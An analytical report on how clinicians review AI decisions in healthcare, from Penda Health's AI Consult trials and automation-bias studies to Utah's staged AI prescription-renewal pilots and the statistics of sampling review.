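False alarms are a likely reason dispatchers ignored correct alerts. About 82% of the randomised alerts concerned patients who were not in cardiac arrest. Someone who has seen four false alarms for every real one may reasonably trust the caller's voice more than the screen. Blomberg and colleagues did not test whether such alert fatigue explained the result.

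If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and 2.7% more emergency dispatches in total. Many services would probably accept the extra responses, since a missed arrest is usually fatal. The result supports letting software send an ambulance without waiting for approval. Automatic dispatch would solve only part of the problem, though, because a dispatcher would still have to recognise the arrest to tell the caller how to do chest compressions.

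### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested the reverse arrangement, in which a clinician decides and software checks for mistakes. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

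Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult reviews the entries so far and shows a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow means there is a comment the clinician can choose to open. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for about every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

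These gains took more than a warning on a screen. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as their colleagues would have done, judging by alerts that the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made several changes:

- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, because slow alerts were arriving after clinicians had moved on.
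- Staff adjusted the instructions so that the tool stopped asking for tests the clinics didn't have.
- Colleagues coached clinicians and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care.
- Managers showed each clinician how often he or she left red alerts unresolved, compared with others.

The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which chance could explain, and 12.7% afterwards. Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits with a red alert on the tool's first check of any section fell from 45% to 35%.

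Penda also had to limit the number of alerts. In early tests, the tool raised red alerts when details of the patient's history were missing. Asking for these details was reasonable, but providing them all would have required too big a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Because of a programming fault, acknowledging one red alert also triggered another check, which could produce a series of pointless warnings.

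The physicians in this study judged the notes without seeing the patients, and pairs of them agreed only moderately on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, but the difference was not significant.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked for a benefit to patients. They followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. So few treatments failed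 in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The tool again improved the notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92% as safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow the rest. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28.4% of cases. This time there were no added incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason for the low figure.

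The Kenyan results are better evidence for using software to check clinicians' decisions than for having clinicians approve decisions made by software. If a clinician at Penda ignores a good alert, the patient gets the same care as without the tool. But when the software decides first, any error that the approving doctor misses reaches the patient.

### What a less accurate reviewer can add

*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that clinicians working with AI outperform both AI alone and clinicians alone. The review does not combine study results statistically, and two trials with language models do not fit its conclusion. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning,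 while the model alone did better than the physicians who used it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve on this with the same written cases by instructing GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the physician's and point out disagreements. This time AI helped the 70 physicians, who scored 82% or 85%, depending on whose opinion came first, compared with 75% without AI. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than the pairs, but there was no sign that adding a physician helped.

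The gap may be wider with newer systems. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

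A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with his or her own every time they disagreed would cut its accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by choosing well when to intervene. If all errors are equally harmful and delay costs nothing, the earlier formula for when review helps depends only on the software's error rate (*p*) and the reviewer's chances of correcting a wrong answer (*c*) and spoiling a right one (*f*). Review then raises accuracy if:

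*c*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

If an AI system is 83% accurate, a reviewer must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to keep accuracy from falling. If the system is 99% accurate, the reviewer must be 99 times as likely. A reviewer who prevents a few deaths but introduces many trivial mistakes could lower overall accuracy and still be worth having.

Reviewers are most likely to reach such ratios when they know something that the software doesn't, most clearly from a physical examination. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda listened to an infant's heart and heard a whooshing sound, which can indicate a heart defect. She credited AI Consult, saying she would normally have missed it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The software had only text to work with, so the clinician had to hear the murmur herself. Simulated cases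 don't give reviewers this advantage, because someone has already written down the findings.

Knowing the context is a less secure advantage for human reviewers. Clinicians at Penda knew which tests their clinic could run, but Penda could put that into the tool's instructions. Software can also search a long record more thoroughly than a busy doctor. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model correctly suspected from a patient's records that lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. Human reviewers probably add more when they know facts that nobody has recorded, such as that a patient lives alone or looks much worse than last week.

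A patient's wishes can also change which decision is right. If tests show that the man's heart isn't getting enough blood, he may have to choose between tablets and a procedure. A more accurate diagnosis won't reveal which risks he would rather take. Software can ask him, but many patients will want to discuss such a choice with someone who is responsible for the advice.

Accountability is valuable even if the clinician is less accurate than the software, because the patient knows who must explain the decision and put mistakes right. But it doesn't help anyone detect an error. A doctor who sees only a summary hasn't examined the man or asked what he wants, so signing the renewal adds little besides accountability. On this evidence, doctors in a service with very accurate software should spend more of their time seeing and speaking to patients than repeating the software's reasoning from the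 same text.

The *Science* study does not establish how much these contributions are worth. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Hiding an AI suggestion until the reviewer has decided could keep it from influencing their judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

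In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored about as well overall as those who gave their own opinion first, and 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model was usually right, so physicians who relied on it would tend to score well. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show which order is better for catching them.

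When the physician went first, the model could see the physician's answer and tended to repeat it, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. This repetition limited its value as a second opinion. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first.

A service can avoid both kinds of influence if the software stores its answer before the doctor enters one and shows it only afterwards. The man's doctor would read his message, choose an urgency and then see the software's disposition. If the two differed, the more urgent one could stand until the doctor had looked again. This takes longer than a single click, so it is better suited to decisions that could lower a patient's urgency than to routine paperwork.

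Some systems are designed not to give an answer. In *Human-Driven Clinical Assessments*, Berge, Guribye and colleagues describe a Norwegian system that suggests topics to nurses during telephone triage and tracks which ones they have covered, but leaves the assessment to them. The nurses have no recommended disposition to accept too readily, although they could still rely too much on the list of topics. The paper reports no results on accuracy or safety.

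### Directing attention to doubtful cases

Reviewers could also spend their time where an error is most likely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

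Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is a useful gain from a simple measure, but the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. The test was probably also easier than real use, because other models may readily recognise an error that a researcher has inserted but tend to share the errors that a model makes by itself.

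A green light might also make reviewers less careful, and it should not. At Penda, the independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. The colours did separate safer visits from riskier ones, but a service that reviewed only the red visits would have missed many errors.

Explanations are a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A fluent paragraph on why jaw pain is usually dental could easily have that effect.

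### Required reasons, caseload limits and planted cases

Some services may want reviewers to give a reason for each decision. In Penda's first month, clinicians had to meet a simpler requirement, acknowledging every red alert, and they often changed nothing. Typing a reason takes more thought than clicking, but people can paste the same sentence each time. Asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree with the software would make approval the easier choice and could worsen automation bias. It would be better to ask for a specific fact whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, such as what the patient said about symptoms during physical effort. A reviewer who can't find the answer then has a reason to call the patient.

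The argument for caseload limits is also indirect. High workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely, so reducing them should help, but this doesn't establish where to set the limit. A service can start with the time a proper check takes. If that is four minutes, a reviewer can check 90 cases in six hours. With 200 cases in the same period, even a conscientious reviewer has less than two minutes for each on average, so the service has in effect chosen a quicker and weaker check. A limit gives reviewers time to check properly but doesn't ensure that they do.

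Planted test cases are invented requests with a known error, which a service mixes into the reviewer's normal queue. The experiments by Qazi and Dratsch used the same principle and show that it can expose failures that reviewers don't notice. In a live service, planted cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though that benefit is more speculative. The service must make sure that no planted case can lead to a real prescription or ambulance. It should also plant some cases in which the software is right, or reviewers may learn to reject anything that looks like a test.

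Planting errors also makes the catch rate practical to measure. If one real case in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a service needs about 100,000 cases to collect 100 such errors, and someone has to find the ones the reviewers missed. If the service plants 100 errors, it already knows where they are. If reviewers catch 60 of them, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

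### What to measure

Services often know how frequently reviewers approve the software's proposals, because the system records every click. Approval rates are very weak evidence of safety, however. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, 40 of them wrong, and three reviewers each check all 1,000. Every change a reviewer makes either corrects a wrong proposal or spoils a right one.

| | Approves everything | Reads and judges | Changes cases at random |
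|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong proposals corrected, out of 40 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Right proposals spoiled, out of 960 | 0 | 20 | 48 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 30 | 86 |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, but one reduces the number of wrong decisions and the other more than doubles it. The good reviewer catches three-quarters of the errors but also spoils 20 correct answers, so the total falls only from 40 to 30. A service that counted only the errors caught would greatly overestimate this reviewer's benefit.

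Penda's measure, the share of visits that end with an unresolved red alert, is more informative because error rates were higher when alerts went unresolved. But clinicians score better on it by resolving alerts, even when the tool is wrong. The later audit avoided this problem by having experts judge both the advice and the clinician's response. It covered only red alerts, however, so it could not find errors the tool had missed.

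A service therefore needs to test reviewers with planted errors and also check a random sample of real cases, including approved ones. Independent clinicians should judge the sample without knowing what the software proposed or what the reviewer decided. The results should separate under-triage from over-triage and give more weight to serious harm, so that catching many minor errors doesn't offset missing a heart attack. The service should also compare the reviewed decisions with what the software would have done alone, because accurate software can make review look successful even if the reviewers add little.

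The planted cases should include omissions as well as visible mistakes. A service could invent a patient like the man with the jaw ache, then give some reviewers only a summary that mentions just his tablets, and give others both the summary and his message. If the first group approves the renewal and the second group calls him, more training in vigilance won't fix the problem, but showing every reviewer the message might.

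## Reducing review in stages: Utah's prescription pilots

If reviewers miss many errors and reverse some correct decisions, a service may want to stop checking every case once its software has a good record. Utah is testing this with prescriptions. Since January 2026, people there have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic for a prescription renewal, which costs $4. Physicians are supposed to review every case at first and eventually only a small sample.

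Utah law allows a state office to suspend certain rules for a limited time so a company can test a product, provided the agency that regulates the field agrees. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

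### How the software decides on a renewal

The software can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A request goes through six steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
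3. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, an American network for prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician takes over.
4. The software interviews the patient.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

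The interview has eight parts. The software confirms the exact drug and dose, the condition the drug treats, and whether the drug is working. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health (including whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests), allergies, and symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

If the man with the jaw ache lived in Utah, these questions would give him several chances to mention it. But the symptom questions are about his tablets and blood pressure, so he may still leave it out. His answers would then look like those of a man with a healthy heart.

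A case can reach a physician in three ways. The software must escalate it if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. Pharmacists are a useful check on doses and interactions, but they probably won't see the interview.

The agreement excludes controlled substances and limits how many renewals patients can have before they must see a clinician in person or by video. The signed list contains 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners.

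### Three phases, and 250 of what

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review outcomes once a year.

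Moving from phase one to phase two makes each renewal a delegated action (a change from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale of autonomy). Every prescription still has a physician's name on it, but that physician may not have seen the case before the patient collects the tablets.

Reports differ on whether the 250-prescription threshold applies to the whole pilot or to each group of medicines, because the state changed the rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval.

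This is a big improvement for the less common drugs. The signed list sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes, and only five are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, 250 renewals would have included about seven from that class. The software could have qualified to renew blood thinners on its own mostly by handling allergy tablets and vitamins. If the new groups match the nine classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups advance.

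The new rule leaves another gap in the agreement. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the software, but the agreement sets no minimum rate, even though the Office's FAQ describes a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for reducing review.

### Results up to September 2026

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the physicians who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The software would have issued the other 9% despite the physicians' disagreement.

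Most of these disagreements may have been minor. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another, and that the software tended to be too cautious. Some of the 9% probably concerned questions on which doctors reasonably differ.

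The first figures published outside the company and the state were less favourable. In October 2026 the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. This can be consistent with the 72%, because some requests may have ended before the software made any recommendation, for example when an identity check failed or the drug wasn't on the list. But the service has so far done less for access than the 72% suggests.

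Doctronic reports 97% agreement between physicians and its software, and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the results for the state. They flagged 13 renewals over safety, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI in each case. Nonalgorithmic doesn't say how many cases they had reviewed. The flagged share would be more than 2% if they had reviewed every completed renewal, and about 0.6% if they had reviewed all 2,317 requests. Nobody has reported harm to these patients, and Doctronic's own physicians may have stopped the renewals. Still, two doctors' independent safety objections are stronger evidence of an error than one reviewer's disagreement.

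The pilot seems to have stayed in phase one throughout this period. The state said in April that it was in phase one, Fierce Healthcare reported the same in its account of the five-month results, and the FAQ in late October listed no group of medicines that had advanced. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups could have reached 250 renewals. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing after that required a new decision by the Office.

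### What error-free cases can prove

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that physicians find none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When they find none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or roughly 3 ÷ *n* for large *n*.

| Renewals with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors at that rate in 10,000 renewals |
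|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 3,500 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first row shows why the old rule was so weak for blood thinners. Under the new rule, even a perfect record in phase one would not rule out a serious error in one of every 84 renewals in that group. The true rate could also be zero, since one in 84 is only an upper bound.

These bounds assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If reviewers notice only 60%, the bound rises from 1.2% to 2.0% after 250 cases, and from 0.3% to 0.5% after 1,000. The bounds also assume that later patients resemble the early ones. The first people to use a new AI service may be younger or healthier than those who come later, or they may be unable to get an appointment elsewhere.

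The software may change too, because under the agreement Doctronic plans to update its guidelines regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. This could improve the system, but the version that works alone in phase three may not be the one that physicians checked in phase one.

A longer first phase would help only slowly at the current volume. The AI has completed fewer than 70 renewals a month, so reaching 3,000 would take almost four years, and a pilot can last only three years even with two extensions.

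The agreement also doesn't provide for a comparison group of patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The pilot therefore can't show whether a serious error rate of 0.3% would be better or much worse than that of tired doctors who approve renewals between appointments.

### What a monthly sample can find

Reviewing 5–10% of renewals in phase three would be a weaker check than it may seem. Suppose the service issues 10,000 renewals a month and each has a 0.1% chance of being seriously wrong, which gives about ten serious errors a month. A 5% sample contains 500 renewals, and the chance that it includes at least one of these errors is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. For a 10% sample, the chance is 63%.

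| | 5% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sample contains an error | 39% | 63% |
| Chance that the reviewer finds one, if reviewers notice 60% of errors | 26% | 45% |

With the 5% sample, this reviewer has a 41% chance of finding no errors for three months in a row. About 30 patients would receive a wrong renewal in that time.

Reviewing only a sample also makes it slower to detect that the software has got worse. Suppose the service raises an alarm when a month's 5% sample contains two or more errors, and the reviewers make no mistakes. At the original error rate, chance alone would trigger the alarm in 9% of months. If an update tripled the error rate, the alarm would have a 44% chance of going off each month, so the service would have a 56% chance of missing the change in the first month.

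At Doctronic's current volume, a 5–10% sample would be three to seven cases a month, so a physician might as well read every case rather than a sample.

For a larger service, the choice of cases to review matters as much as the number. The service could review every renewal of a blood thinner and 2% of renewals for allergy tablets. It should select part of the sample at random, because reviewers can't target problems they don't yet know about. It should also include refusals, since a patient wrongly refused a blood-pressure drug can be harmed.

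Some dangers, such as a jaw ache the man never mentioned, won't be in the record. To find them, someone has to phone a sample of patients and ask how they are, or check whether any later went to hospital.

### Legion, August and Nolla

Utah has since approved other pilots, some with stricter conditions. In one, Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies this pilot partly by a shortage of mental health care, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. The conditions in the table come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

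Nolla Health's pilot goes further in another respect, because its software may diagnose acne and prescribe a first treatment. The state announced it in October 2026 as part of a group of pilots that includes one for physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
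| Task | Renewing about 190 drugs | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | Diagnosing acne and starting creams or gels |
| Prior review | First 250 prescriptions in each group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions, over hundreds of cases |
| Later review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases, with a 99% pass mark | Weekly |
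| Final stage | 5–10% sample | Sampling, and audits after incidents | At least a 10% sample, and every reported adverse event or disagreement |

August AI, the third company with a renewal pilot, follows the same general pattern. Physicians review every renewal until the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement, and then the software can send renewals straight to the pharmacy.

Legion's pass marks allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. Doctronic would fail that test with the 91% agreement in the five-month results, and even with its own figure of 97%. But a higher pass mark isn't necessarily safer. If two doctors agree only about 91% of the time, a 98% agreement rate between software and its reviewer may be inflated by automation bias. In a single percentage, a disagreement over a 30-day or 90-day supply also counts the same as a missed sign of bleeding. The American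 College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish safety.

Nolla's rules handle this better because they count serious failures separately. The software must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or have severe acne, and it can't advance if it misses any of them. The strength of this test depends on how many such patients turn up. If only ten of the first 300 patients should be excluded, software that catches all ten could still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. Testing it on invented patients would quickly provide more cases.

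The risk of a prescription depends more on the drug and the patient's current condition than on whether the prescription is new. Starting a drug usually calls for more caution than renewing one, and a wrong diagnosis is possible even with acne. But Nolla can prescribe only a few topical treatments, such as azelaic acid, and a first tube of that is probably safer than another 90 days of a blood thinner for someone whose kidneys are failing.

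### The medical board's call for suspension

The head of Utah's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of Doctronic's pilot from the news. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, also reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot. In an April letter, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They worried that the software would renew drugs with side effects and interactions without the necessary clinical oversight.

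The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two officials responsible replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it started and that many of the safeguards they suggested were in place. The officials argued mainly that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician still approved every renewal. They also noted that the board's role is advisory, and offered to share data with it.

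This is a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension. While physicians review every case, stopping the pilot would protect few patients and end the collection of evidence. But it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when that review stops. Phase one could be safe because of the physicians, so its safety would reveal little about how the software performs without them.

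Little evidence supported the pilot before its launch. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video or telephone consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Choosing a treatment for a new, short-term problem, as in urgent care, is a different task from noticing at renewal that an existing treatment is no longer safe. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but notes the limited evidence before launch and calls for independent evaluation and public reporting.

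The state has since made some concessions to the critics. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals, and outside evaluators will vet new ones. About 40 proposals are waiting for review, according to the state's slides. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that accepting one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

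### Renewing a drug without the patient's records

Another dispute concerns the data available to the software. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not blood tests, blood-pressure readings or a doctor's notes. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues write: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, considers three options:

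- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a drug only if it can retrieve the patient's health record or the patient has a free video or telephone appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these, but patients can decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The Office recommends option B. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals are often made with little information too. Doctors covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue, online clinics renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill for up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Option A would also exclude some of the people who most need the service. According to one estimate in the memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

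The memo acknowledges that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old test results and notes are also most useful in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.

The memo's weakest claim is that full records would add little because the drug list already excludes anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring. The same memo proposes requiring blood tests for three kinds of drug on that list, and it names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list. Option B may be reasonable for many drugs, but this argument doesn't support it for all of them.

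A better rule would depend on the drug. Patients could renew an allergy tablet without sharing their records, but renewing a drug that needs a kidney test would require a recent result. Patients without one could get a short supply and an appointment for the test, which is safer than refusing the renewal or giving them another 90 days of the drug without a result.

### Drugs that are not low-risk to renew

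Mello considers most of the listed drugs low-risk, which seems right. But that isn't enough to justify a single permission for the whole list, because two kinds of drug on it carry more risk.

Flecainide controls irregular heart rhythms, but it can cause fatal ones in people with narrowed heart arteries. Suppose the man with the jaw ache took it as well as his blood-pressure tablets. His ache could be the first sign that flecainide has become dangerous for him, but the bottle, the dose and the pharmacy record would be the same as last year. Experts had reviewed the list before the launch and removed several riskier drugs, but flecainide stayed on it. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office proposed removing it. According to the FAQ, it has now been removed, as has a headache drug containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence.

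Anticoagulants such as apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent strokes and clots but can cause serious bleeding. The risk can grow if a patient's kidney function worsens, they start taking a common painkiller such as ibuprofen, or they are about to have an operation. Stopping the drug suddenly is also dangerous, so a patient who runs out while waiting a week for a doctor's approval could have a stroke.

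The May memo proposes sensible conditions for these two drugs and for clopidogrel, which also prevents clots. The software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, patients would have to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, and current blood tests would have to be on file. The memo doesn't mention ticagrelor, which is on the drug list and carries a similar bleeding risk. The FAQ lists a few changes to the contract, including the removal of flecainide, but not these conditions, though the state's slides mention clearer procedures for certain drugs.

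The table suggests how a service might treat different drugs. Except for the apixaban conditions and the removal of flecainide, it is based on reasoning, not a trial.

| Drug | What could make renewal unsafe | Suggested authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cetirizine, for allergies | Little, in most adults | Delegated after testing |
| Lisinopril, for blood pressure | Pregnancy, worse kidney function, high potassium | Delegated only with a recent blood test and no new symptoms |
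| Apixaban, for clots | Bleeding, worse kidney function, a planned operation | Short supply at once if every warning question is answered "no", then later review of every case |
| Nitroglycerin, for angina | The patient needs it more often than before | Prior review the same day |
| Flecainide, for irregular rhythms | New disease of the heart's arteries | Prior review by a clinician who has the patient's records |

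### The case for delegating some renewals fully

Jia and colleagues proposed letting software act alone for some patients, and not only to save time. They argue that clinicians and software have different strengths, so a service may get better results by dividing cases between them than by having a clinician check everything. They apply the idea to software that examines tissue samples, with criteria that determine in advance which cases it may handle alone.

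The evidence that reviewers miss errors and sometimes make good decisions worse supports part of this argument. A physician who approves hundreds of renewals a day has in effect already delegated them to the software. It would be more honest to acknowledge this, test the software properly and use the physician's time for patients who need an examination.

Delays in renewing prescriptions can also harm patients. The Office's memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Many of these patients have reasons other than a slow renewal, so faster renewals would prevent only some of the deaths. There isn't yet good evidence that the pilot prevents any.

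The main counterargument is that a renewal is often a chance to find out what has changed. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. A service can respond by limiting the number of renewals between visits, as Utah does. That protects patients whose condition changes slowly, but not the man with the jaw ache, who may be unable to wait six months for a visit.

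Delegation therefore depends on choosing the right cases, and the software can choose only on the basis of what it knows. For a drug like lisinopril, a cautious set of criteria would be:

- A clinician has seen the patient within the past year.
- The dose has not changed, and the pharmacy record matches the bottle.
- Any blood tests that the drug requires are recent and acceptable.
- The patient has answered "no" to a fixed list of questions about warning signs, including discomfort in the chest, jaw or arms during physical effort.
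- The patient hasn't mentioned any other symptom.

A case that fails any of these conditions would go to a physician. On current evidence, full delegation is easy to defend for cetirizine and plausible for lisinopril under these conditions. It is premature for apixaban, because a few hundred error-free cases can't rule out a rate of serious errors that would be unacceptable for that drug.

### When to return to prior review

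Reducing review in stages is safe only if earlier levels of review can be restored. For Nolla and the physical therapy pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. The signed Doctronic agreement has no such clause. The Office can end the agreement at any time, or demand a plan if the company breaks its obligations, but officials may hesitate to end a whole pilot over one bad renewal.

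Doctronic's pilot should have a rule like Nolla's, with some additional triggers:

- The software renews a drug despite a warning sign that should have stopped it, even if the patient is unharmed.
- The company changes the language model, its instructions or the clinical rules in a way that could affect decisions.
- The pharmacy records or another source of information becomes unavailable.
- Reviewers find more errors than a limit set in advance, counted over several months because a single month's sample contains so few.
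- The share of cases that the software escalates falls sharply without an explanation.
- Reviewers fall behind with the sample, or miss too many planted errors.

The return should be automatic, so that nobody has to persuade the company first. It can often be limited to one group of medicines. For example, a missed bleed is a reason to review all blood thinners, but not vitamins. If the cause could affect all drugs, as a new language model could, all of them should go back. Before a group advances again, the count of error-free cases should restart from zero with the corrected software.

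A large service could find this hard. If it issues 10,000 renewals a month and a proper check takes four minutes, full review needs about 670 physician hours a month. A company that has stopped employing those physicians can't bring them back immediately, and its patients would run out of tablets while they waited. The agreement should therefore require enough physicians on call to take over renewals for the riskiest groups straight away. For many other patients, a pharmacist's emergency refill could cover the wait.

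## What the law requires and who answers for harm

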